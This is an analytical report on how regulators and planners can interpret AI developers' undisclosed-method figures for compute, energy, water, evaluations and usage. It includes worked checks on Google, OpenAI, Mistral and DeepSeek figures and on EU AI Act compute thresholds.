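# How governance bodies should weigh AI developers' figures when the method behind them is undisclosed

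## What developers report and what governance bodies cannot see

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish numbers about their own systems, called developer-supplied figures. These include how much computing it took to train a model, how much electricity and water the training used, how the model scored on tests, how many people use it, and how often something went wrong. Governance bodies (regulators, legislatures, courts, planning authorities, official scientific panels) rely on these figures, often because nobody else holds the data. But companies frequently publish a number without the method behind it, so officials have to use it without knowing exactly what it measures.

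Most of these numbers fall into four kinds. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as additions and multiplications. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. Energy and water figures cover electricity, cooling water and the resulting emissions. Meta stated in its model card, the document that accompanies a model's release, that training had emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Evaluation scores are a model's results on a test. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the success rate of new "frontier preview models" at 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw, but did not name who ran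 the test. The fourth kind is usage and incident counts. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT is approaching one billion weekly active users. An incident count needs such a total as its denominator, since fifty misuse cases are a far higher rate among a thousand users than among a billion.

How accurate a figure needs to be depends on how a governance body uses it. A scientific panel summarises evidence, so it can print a doubtful number with a caveat and revise it the next year. A regulator applies a threshold, so the size of the possible error matters. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including experiments. AI21's reported figure of 6 × 10²³ is below that threshold. But if it describes only the final training run, and the earlier experiments used as much computing again, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ and the rule would apply. If the threshold were 10²⁵, the rule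 would apply only if the true total were nearly seventeen times the reported figure.

A planning authority has a different need, because sizing a grid connection requires a figure for power (energy per hour) rather than a yearly or per-model total. AI21 also reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over thirty days, that is an average draw of about 0.8 to 1.1 megawatts. Over ten days it is 2.4 to 3.2 megawatts, and the peak would be higher still. Without the duration, the planner cannot use even an accurate total to size the connection.

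### Five things a developer can leave out

A methodology is opaque when the developer has disclosed too little about it for an outsider to repeat or test it. Disclosure can fall short in several ways, so it helps to specify what is missing.

Meta's model card gives two emissions figures for the same training, 1,999 tons and zero tons. The 1,999 figure is "location-based", which means it reflects the power grids where the computers ran. The zero is "market-based" and credits Meta with the clean electricity it buys. Meta published both and labelled them. If a company published only the zero, under the heading "emissions from training", the number would be defensible, but almost every reader would misunderstand it.

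A figure also depends on its system boundary, meaning what the measurement includes and what it leaves out. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to find good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for the further training and experiments that followed. Either $2 million or $10 million could be an honest answer to what the model cost to train. Compute figures have the same ambiguity, which is why Wan and colleagues ask companies to report compute separately for the final run and the whole project.

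The sample is the set of tasks, users, prompts or days behind the figure. Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average exchange with a chatbot, which depends on the exchanges they included. In testing, some of the sample may have been in the training data, in which case the model had already been trained on the answers. None of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

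Procedure means everything that happens between the sample and the number. For electricity, this includes whether the company read a meter or multiplied a chip's rated power by its hours of use. For an evaluation, it includes the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the scaffold (the software and tools around the model during the test) and the elicitation (the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability). Small choices in an evaluation can change a score considerably, so the index team treats a test as reproducible only if the company has released both code and prompts.

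Selection means choosing which results, model versions or periods to publish after seeing the results. It is probably the hardest omission to spot from outside, because a developer can fully document one test and leave out four others. Developers' incentives suggest that it may occur. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a product, while bad risk scores could invite lawsuits. Of the thirteen companies they studied, twelve published capability evaluations, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. This gap does not prove selection, because it would also appear if the other companies had run fewer risk tests.

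### Opaque, false, or merely confidential

An opaque figure, one whose method is undisclosed, may still be correct. A false figure is one that the developer's own method, properly carried out, would not produce. An authority needs evidence about the true value to call a figure false, but it only needs to list what the developer left out to call it opaque. An official who treats every undisclosed method as a lie will lose arguments they could have won by listing what was missing.

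An independent inspector can examine a confidential method under an agreement not to publish it. Trust in the figure then depends on who paid for the inspection, what the inspector was free to examine, and whether the inspector could have announced a disagreement. Without such an inspection, a company's statement that its method is a trade secret gives no reason to trust the figure.

Sometimes a developer does not have the figure. A company that trains on rented machines may depend on its cloud provider for energy data. IBM and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from the customers who run their models. The index team gives credit to a developer that admits such a gap and names the party holding the information. A regulator can then send its next request to that party.

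### The UN panel on who designs the tests

The UN panel is the broadest official attempt so far to assess the evidence on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, it has forty members, whose three-year term began in February 2026, and it must report every year. *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, in Arab News, quotes the resolution as asking the panel for assessments "synthesizing" existing research, so the panel mostly works with what others, including developers, have produced. It does not cover military uses. It aims to inform policy without prescribing any, and it is not a regulator. Its first publication, in July 2026, was a preliminary report, and United Nations (2026) announced the first comprehensive one for 2027.

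The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found an "information asymmetry" between companies and society in safety testing. Developers largely design the evaluations of their own systems. Some laws compel disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Because AI lacks the rigorous independent assessment used in pharmaceuticals and aviation, the panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel added that leading companies define their own risk thresholds for restricting a model's release, with no standard evaluation or external verification.

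The panel reached a qualitative judgement and did not count how often governments asked for data and failed to get it. For the finding on safety testing, it cites one source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first-named author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the panel. An official who quotes both documents is therefore quoting roughly one assessment rather than two independent ones. Still, the claim is modest, qualified by "largely" and "primarily", and the public record of what companies disclose fits it well.

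The asymmetry extends beyond safety tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that there is no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects across the full life cycle, and no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Even the developer may not see how people use a model that anyone can download. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, so if a developer handed over everything, the ministry receiving it might have nobody who could understand it.

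### How much companies disclose, and which way it is going

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best systematic count of what companies make public. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere score large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, two researchers independently judged each of 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if nobody has checked that the information is accurate.

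The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and the figures that governance bodies most need were among the scarcest:

| Figure | Companies publishing it, of 13 | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | 2 (IBM, Writer) | Any figure from the other 11 |
| Energy and water for the final training run | 2 (IBM, Writer) | Any key environmental information from 10 companies |
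| Capability scores | 12 | Code and prompts from all but 2 companies; overlap with training data from all 13 |
| Risk evaluations, published at release | 4 | Reproducible tests from 3 of the 4 |
| Detailed statistics on the amount of usage | 0 | A reliable denominator for incident counts |

Wan and colleagues compared their results with outside estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, and found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute were also the most opaque about it. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators, while IBM scored on every one and got 95 out of 100 overall. The index team takes this spread as evidence that secrecy is mainly a company's choice. That seems right in the sense that IBM's disclosures show a developer can publish these numbers. But some companies may lose more than others by publishing, since the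 team also suggests that firms making huge investments in computing see it as a competitive advantage. IBM's example is therefore weaker evidence about how much OpenAI would lose.

Average scores rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because both the test and the group of companies changed between 2024 and 2025. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. Without the four newcomers (xAI and Midjourney at 14, Alibaba at 26, DeepSeek at 32), the remaining nine companies average about 49, which narrows the drop from 17 points to 9. Even that comparison is rough, since the 2024 average includes companies that have since dropped out.

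Companies' actions are better evidence of a decline because they don't depend on the scoring rules. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the emissions range it gave, 2 to 300 tons, was too wide to be much use. Cooperation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, and 30% in 2025. Seven of the nine companies present in both years scored lower, with Mistral down 37 points and Meta down 29. But Mistral had stopped preparing its own report, and companies that prepare one tend to score higher, so some of its fall may reflect lost cooperation rather than withdrawn information. Disclosure probably got worse between 2024 and 2025, but the averages don't show by how much. The 2025 edition describes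 models that were flagships in May of that year, so a regulator dealing with a newer model should look up that model's own documents.

### From a figure to a decision

An official with a developer-supplied figure in hand can work through five steps, and the order saves effort.

1. Identify what the developer measured. Write down the quantity, the system boundary, the sample, the procedure and the selection, and mark whatever is missing. Anyone who skips this and compares Meta's zero tons with an outside estimate near 2,000 will "discover" a contradiction that does not exist.
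2. Compare the figure with independent evidence, such as hardware counts, electricity records, other people's test runs or user surveys. A rough outside estimate can expose an error of a factor of ten, even if it cannot settle a dispute over ten percent.
3. Get an outsider to check it. Third-party verification means a check by someone who neither produced the figure nor answers to its producer. It takes time and access, so it makes sense to spend it on figures that could change the decision.
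4. Weigh it, by asking how wrong the figure could plausibly be, in which direction, and whether an error of that size would alter the outcome.
5. Act, and record the basis for acting. If the figure is missing or remains unverified, the authority may use a default value, a figure of its own that stands in for the developer's. Either way the file should state the number's provenance: who first produced it, when and how. Otherwise the next official to find it in a government document may well take it for a government finding.

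## Checking energy and water figures

Between June and August 2025, three AI companies published figures for the environmental footprint of a single chatbot answer. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a parenthesis in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). One watt-hour keeps a 10-watt bulb lit for six minutes. In July, Mistral AI reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 mL of water for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). In August, Google engineers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a technical paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which reported 0.24 Wh of electricity, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide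 equivalent and 0.26 mL of water for the median text prompt to Google's assistant, Gemini.

United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* puts the three water figures on one page, in drops, teaspoons and litres, and notes that OpenAI's method is undisclosed. When the figures are converted to millilitres, Mistral's answer seems to need about 170 times as much water as Google's. Mistral may well use more, but we can't work out how much more from these figures because the companies measured different things.

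| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, May 2025 | "Average" query | 400-token answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g, after credit for clean power purchases | Not published | 1.14 g, from local grids |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling on site only | 0.32 mL, boundary unknown | 45 mL, over the life cycle |
| Making the hardware | Carbon only | Unknown | Included |

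### Which machines count

Google's figure is the easiest to break down. Elsworth and colleagues recorded the power Gemini's machines drew, added the data centres' overhead, and divided by the number of prompts in the same period. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips account for 0.14, the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06, machines waiting in reserve for 0.02, and cooling and power conversion for 0.02. The total excludes training, the internet outside Google's data centres and the user's own device.

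The same paper also gives a figure of 0.10 Wh, lower than its main figure of 0.24 Wh. The lower figure counts only the AI chips, which reduces 0.24 to 0.14, and covers only the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt, which reduces 0.14 to 0.10. Google published it to show that a narrow method, close to the one many laboratory tests use, misses more than half of the energy. With every component included, those same data centres use 0.17 Wh per prompt. Google could therefore have defended any of these four figures as the energy of a Gemini prompt, provided it labelled the figure properly.

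Altman's 0.34 Wh has no such label. The full figure would be about 0.58 Wh if his number covers only the chips and OpenAI's other machines add the same proportion as Google's do, or 0.34 Wh if his number already covers everything.

Mistral had the most outside involvement of the three. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. It still didn't publish an energy figure, and an outsider can't calculate one from the carbon figure. At the world average of roughly 420 grams per kilowatt-hour, Mistral's 1.14 grams would correspond to at most 2.7 Wh. On a grid nine-tenths cleaner, as France's roughly is, the maximum would be 27 Wh. These are maximums because part of the carbon comes from making the servers. Mistral's other headline figure is 20,400 tonnes for training its model Mistral Large 2, but the company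 dates it "after 18 months of usage", so a reader can't tell whether it includes the answers the model produced in that time.

### Median and mean

Suppose 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and 10 use 5 Wh each. The median, or middle value, is 0.2 Wh. The mean is 0.68 Wh, since the hundred prompts use 68 Wh in total. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts gives only 20 Wh, which misses about 70% of the electricity.

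Google chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, raise the mean and make it vary over time. Elsworth and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that the median better describes a typical user's prompt. TechStory reports the objection that a median looks low beside the figures from earlier studies, which used averages.

Google's median is also unusual. Its engineers calculated the mean energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini and ranked the models by it. They then found the model that served the middle prompt and published that model's mean. If a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and a large one answers 40% at 3 Wh each, this method gives 0.24 Wh, while the true mean is 1.34 Wh. If the large model's share rose to 51%, the published figure would jump to 3 Wh, although the mean would rise only to 1.65 Wh.

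Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and credits most of the drop to better models. But a company can also lower its median by sending just over half of its prompts to a small model, no matter how much energy the rest use.

A planner or energy ministry needs the mean energy per prompt, because only the mean multiplied by the number of prompts gives a total. Google could easily supply it, since its method starts from each model's total energy and prompt count. Dividing the combined energy by the combined prompt count would give the mean for all text prompts.

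The choice of statistic also makes Google's figure hard to compare with OpenAI's. If Altman's "average" of 0.34 Wh is a mean, OpenAI's median could be well below Google's 0.24 Wh. If it covers only the chips, OpenAI's true figure is higher than 0.34 Wh. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether either is the case, so the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

### Carbon by contract or by grid

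Google's carbon figure and the zero in Meta's model card are market-based, while Mistral's figure is location-based. TechStory reports that Alex de Vries-Gao, who researches the energy use of digital technology, has pressed for location-specific data because contracts for clean power can make emissions look lower than they are where the machines run.

*The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* partly defends Google's use of market-based accounting, which Mytton thinks makes sense for an average over a worldwide fleet. He would also like to see the location-based number, because it would show local effects and help Google avoid accusations of hiding emissions.

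An outsider can do the conversion here because Google published both factors for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after its clean power purchases and 345 before them. At 345, the 0.24 Wh produces about 0.08 grams. Adding the paper's 0.01 grams for hardware and direct emissions gives roughly 0.09 grams, three times the published 0.03. Mistral's 1.14 grams is still about twelve times as high. Model size, answer length and a wider count of manufacturing emissions could contribute to the remaining gap, but the published data don't show how much each one adds.

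### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

Data centres evaporate water to cool their machines. Power stations also consume water, often more, to produce the electricity data centres use. Google counted only the water for its own cooling, at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information". Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* attributes the same complaint, that Google leaves out indirect water use, to Ren and de Vries-Gao. Ren's objection has particular force because Elsworth and colleagues, in Google's paper, call their 0.26 mL "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. The 45 mL estimate is Mistral's life-cycle figure, and the 50 mL estimate comes from a study Ren co-wrote on GPT-3, a much older model,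 which includes water used for power generation.

Google defends the boundary of its water figure by arguing that it counts what the company can control, and that water evaporated on site best represents its effect on local supplies. That is a fair reason to report the figure separately, but not to compare it with totals that include power stations. Still, "hiding" seems too strong, since Google stated what its water figure covers. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called the paper the most transparent estimate yet from a big technology company with a popular AI product. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, sides with Google against The Verge and describes the study as the most comprehensive so far on individual prompts.

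Including the water used outside the data centre would raise Google's figure for a Gemini prompt roughly fourfold on a US average and tenfold on a world average, still a small fraction of Mistral's figure. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), an academic attempt to model the footprint of thirty AI models, uses a US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for this water. That would add 0.75 mL to a Gemini prompt, for a total of about 1 mL. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses a world average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would bring the total to about 2.7 mL. Much of the difference between the two totals is geographic, because the US grid uses far less water per kilowatt-hour than the world average.

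Similarly, dividing Altman's water figure for OpenAI by his electricity figure gives 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the water figure included power generation, the result should be above 3 on an average US grid. OpenAI therefore probably counted only on-site cooling, as Google did. But Jegham and colleagues give just 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour for on-site water at Microsoft, which they name as the host of OpenAI's models, so on-site cooling alone doesn't explain Altman's figures well either.

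An official can settle most of these differences with one letter to the company, asking for:

- the service's total electricity and total prompts over the same month, which give the mean;
- the split between chips, other processors, idle machines and cooling;
- carbon on both the market-based and the location-based method;
- water evaporated on site, plus electricity use by region, so that the authority can estimate the water used at power stations;
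- a list of the models and kinds of prompt included, with the dates.

Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that Google has itself called for more consistent measurement across the industry, so it would be awkward for the company to refuse.

### What outsiders have measured and modelled

Some independent estimates come from researchers who run a model on their own hardware and meter its energy use. This is direct evidence, but it works only for models that anyone can download. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found that 84% of usage in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact.

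Even when energy use can be metered, the results can differ widely. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of one open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and found a sixfold difference, from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. Batching probably explains part of this gap. A commercial service processes many prompts at once on the same chips, which spreads the energy among them, whereas some benchmarks run prompts one at a time.

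For closed models, researchers have to infer the energy. Jegham and colleagues took published measurements of how fast the models respond and then calculated, in simplified form:

energy per query = (waiting time + writing time) × the query's share of machine power × data-centre overhead

Outsiders can measure response times, but their estimates of the share of a machine's power that a query uses depend on guesses about the hardware, the size of the model and the number of queries running together. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight queries at once and estimated that a short query to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, used 0.42 Wh. With everything else unchanged, the estimate would be 0.21 Wh if sixteen queries shared the machine and 0.84 Wh if four did.

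In 2025, Epoch AI used different modelling to estimate that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 Wh. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh lies between the two outside estimates. This agreement is useful evidence against a tenfold error for short text queries, but it can't confirm the second digit. It also doesn't show that 0.34 Wh is right for all of ChatGPT, because both outside estimates describe an ordinary query to a single model.

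Long tasks use far more energy. Jegham and colleagues put a 10,000-token prompt with a 1,500-token answer at more than 33 Wh for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. That is about eighty times their figure for the short GPT-4o query. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. Aczel and colleagues put a long, high-resolution video clip at over 400 Wh.

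None of the three companies' figures covers such work separately. The Decoder complained that Google gave no average prompt length and left out document analysis, images and video. Suppose that 98 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the other two are agent tasks that each use 500 times as much. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 2.6 Wh, about eleven times the median. If agents do a growing share of a service's work, the energy used by a typical text prompt is a poor guide to the service's total energy use.

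The figures also go out of date quickly. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. A simple prompt in late 2026 may therefore use much less energy than one in mid-2025, though the average request may use more. An official should ask the company for a current figure before reusing one from 2025. The company may not provide it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported, in a story that Aczel and colleagues cite, that OpenAI would not disclose the energy use of its new model, GPT-5.

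### Totals for the whole sector

Sector totals do not depend on how a prompt is defined, and they are usually the first figures grid planners see. They cover all data centres, including those used for video streaming, shopping and company records. They are measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Source and date | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | – | 945 TWh |
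| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 TWh | 980 TWh |
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| UN University, June 2026 | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh | 290 gigawatts |

Probably only two of the three producers in the table are independent. Aczel and colleagues give no source for the 448 TWh, but Gartner (2025), a market research company, had published the same number the previous November as a forecast for that year, which had six weeks left. The UN University team cite the same Gartner press release for the 93 TWh they attribute to AI. That figure also appears in CRN Asia's *Electricity demand for data centres to grow 16% in 2025*. Their 945 TWh for 2030 comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

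The number then seemed more authoritative each time it was repeated. The university's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), presented 448 TWh among the report's findings. An Associated Press story, printed in the Jamaica Gleaner as *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026), credited it to the UN University report. A ministry that took the number from the newspaper would think it was a United Nations measurement, when it was almost certainly a company's forecast.

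Gartner's 2025 figure of 448 TWh is about 8% below the IEA's 485 TWh. Gartner put growth that year at 16%, which implies about 386 TWh for 2024, while the IEA put it at 17%, which implies about 415 TWh. Gartner's implied 2024 figure is therefore also lower, by about 7%. Since the gap is similar in both years and the growth rates are close, it seems to reflect a steady difference in what the two organisations count, such as which facilities or equipment, more than a disagreement about what happened in 2025. Neither organisation's summary gives enough detail to confirm this.

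Mixing the two series gives a misleading growth rate. Aczel and colleagues give 415 TWh for 2024, which matches the IEA's series, and 448 TWh for 2025. A reader who calculates growth from these gets 8%, half of what either producer found. The footnote for the 415 TWh figure doesn't help because it leads to a table of Africa's population.

Gartner's 93 TWh is the consumption of "AI-optimised servers", but Aczel and colleagues call it the consumption of "AI workloads", which isn't quite the same because some AI runs on ordinary servers. Their water total, 4.5 trillion litres for 2025, covers the water used to produce the electricity and excludes direct cooling in data centres. Google's per-prompt figure covers only direct cooling. The two water figures don't overlap, so neither can be used to check the other.

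The published central forecasts of data-centre electricity use in 2030 range only from 945 to 980 TWh, perhaps a narrower range than anyone's knowledge justifies. The IEA's 2025 work included three alternative cases, for faster growth, greater efficiency and tighter bottlenecks. Gartner (2026) has since forecast 290 gigawatts of data-centre power demand in 2030. Gartner's gigawatt figures can't be continuous draw, because its 132 gigawatts for 2026, running all year, would use 1,156 TWh, about twice the 565 TWh it forecasts for that year. If the ratio of energy to power stayed the same, 290 gigawatts would mean about 1,240 TWh in 2030, a quarter more than Gartner forecast seven months earlier.

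Forecasts as high as 1,500 TWh also circulate. That isn't absurd compared with 1,240, but before using such a forecast in a planning document, an official should find out who produced it, when, and whether it was a central forecast or an extreme case.

### Two numbers that lost their origin

The best-known claim about AI and energy is that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. He was talking about cost, not energy, and had no connection with OpenAI. An estimate published in October 2023 applied his factor of ten to a figure of 0.3 Wh per search from a 2009 Google blog post, which gave about 3 Wh per exchange.

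The claim therefore comes from multiplying a fourteen-year-old energy figure by a cost ratio that a rival company's chairman mentioned offhand. Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold ratio, while only five urged caution or called for transparency. Specialists have also lost track of where the estimate came from. Elsworth and colleagues describe what appears to be the same 2023 estimate, by de Vries, as a calculation from chip specifications and prompt lengths.

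The claim was still in official use in June 2026. Aczel and colleagues calculate that if all 5 trillion yearly searches moved to an AI mode at 3 Wh each, ten times the energy of a conventional search, they would use 15 TWh. They add that real AI searches vary widely and often use far less. Two months earlier, the IEA had considered a nearly identical scenario, in which simple AI text queries replace all conventional searches, and estimated less than 4 TWh. Both figures come from respected international bodies, so a legislator could cite either.

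In a second, smaller example, a student journal attributes a figure of 390,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) to an "OpenAI disclosure". Altman's post gives only per-query figures, so the number must come from elsewhere, and the paper by Jegham and colleagues is a likely source. They built a model because OpenAI had disclosed so little, and they estimate GPT-4o's yearly emissions at 138,125 to 163,441 tonnes, using 0.3528 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the emissions by that rate gives about 391,500 to 463,300 MWh, and the lower end rounds to the journal's figure. The journal therefore very probably mistook the low end of an academic estimate for a company disclosure.

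Jegham and colleagues' estimate of 391,500 MWh a year was repeated without their names or assumptions. Their headline figures, 0.42 Wh for a short query and 700 million queries a day, multiply to only about 107,000 MWh a year. To reach 391,500 MWh at that daily count, the average query would have to use about 1.5 Wh, so the total must include longer prompts, growing use or both. Aczel and colleagues multiply the same 0.42 Wh by 2.5 billion prompts a day and get 383,000 MWh a year for ChatGPT. The 383,000 in a UN University report and the 390,000 in an "OpenAI disclosure" therefore come from the same academic model, with daily query counts that differ more than threefold. An official who found both figures would naturally think that two sources agreed.

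## Checking compute and training cost figures

A compute figure has direct legal consequences in the EU, where the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, though it can argue that the model doesn't belong in this class.

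The same regime has two other compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. To check this, the company needs the original model's training compute, which its developer may never have published.

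The developer makes the initial estimate of compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

Regulators use compute because a company knows it before release and it rises with both ability and spending. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call it the best proxy available before a model is deployed. They also warn that the link between the compute used in a model's main training run and its abilities has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning at length when they answer.

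### What the Commission counts

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which computing to count towards a model's training total. The general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts.

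Developers may leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- research that helped only through the lessons people drew from it, and failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs taught this one, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during training;
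- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access.

The EU figure lies between the compute of the final run and that of the whole project, so an official can't substitute any of the three for another. Distillation probably makes the largest difference. A developer can report a small total for a small model trained on a huge model's outputs, although the compute used to generate those outputs still counts if they are private.

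Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A governance body therefore has good reason to ask for the calculation behind any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

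### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The 10²⁵ threshold was probably still in force in late 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it and that the Commission could do so alone through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models looked likely to exceed the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the threshold.

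The status of the guidelines is less clear. Mayer Brown dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is probably a mistake, since it is exactly a year after the original publication, but the first could refer to newer guidance. The 10²³ indicator Mayer Brown describes has not changed. Anyone citing the rules should check Article 51 of the amended Act and the current guidelines on the Commission's website.

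There is no formal standard to use instead. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. However, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expects developers to have already checked whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria.

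### Two calculations, tried on DeepSeek-V3

The European Commission describes two standard ways to estimate compute. The first starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training process corrects it. The second calculation starts from the machines:

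compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the training run achieves.

If a company publishes the inputs to both formulas, an outsider can compare the results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published them in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training, on Nvidia's H800 chips. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

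An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. At that speed, 2.664 million GPU-hours would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first result is 35% of this, which is normal utilisation for a large training run, so DeepSeek's inputs are consistent with each other.

The comparison can also catch an official's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The Commission gives the first formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and tells developers to enter the total number. An official who entered 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3 would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the systemic-risk threshold. That figure is impossible, because the chips would have had to run at more than six times their top speed.

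Utilisation is the weak point of the second formula because outsiders usually have to guess it. The Commission assumes 50% in two worked examples. With DeepSeek's chip-hours, that assumption would give 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 44% above the result of the first formula. A reasonable guess about one input can therefore shift the estimate by more than the 30% margin.

DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Measured against the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's utilisation was about 17%. It would have needed about 53% to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the hours it reported. If those hours are right, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training almost certainly stayed below the threshold.

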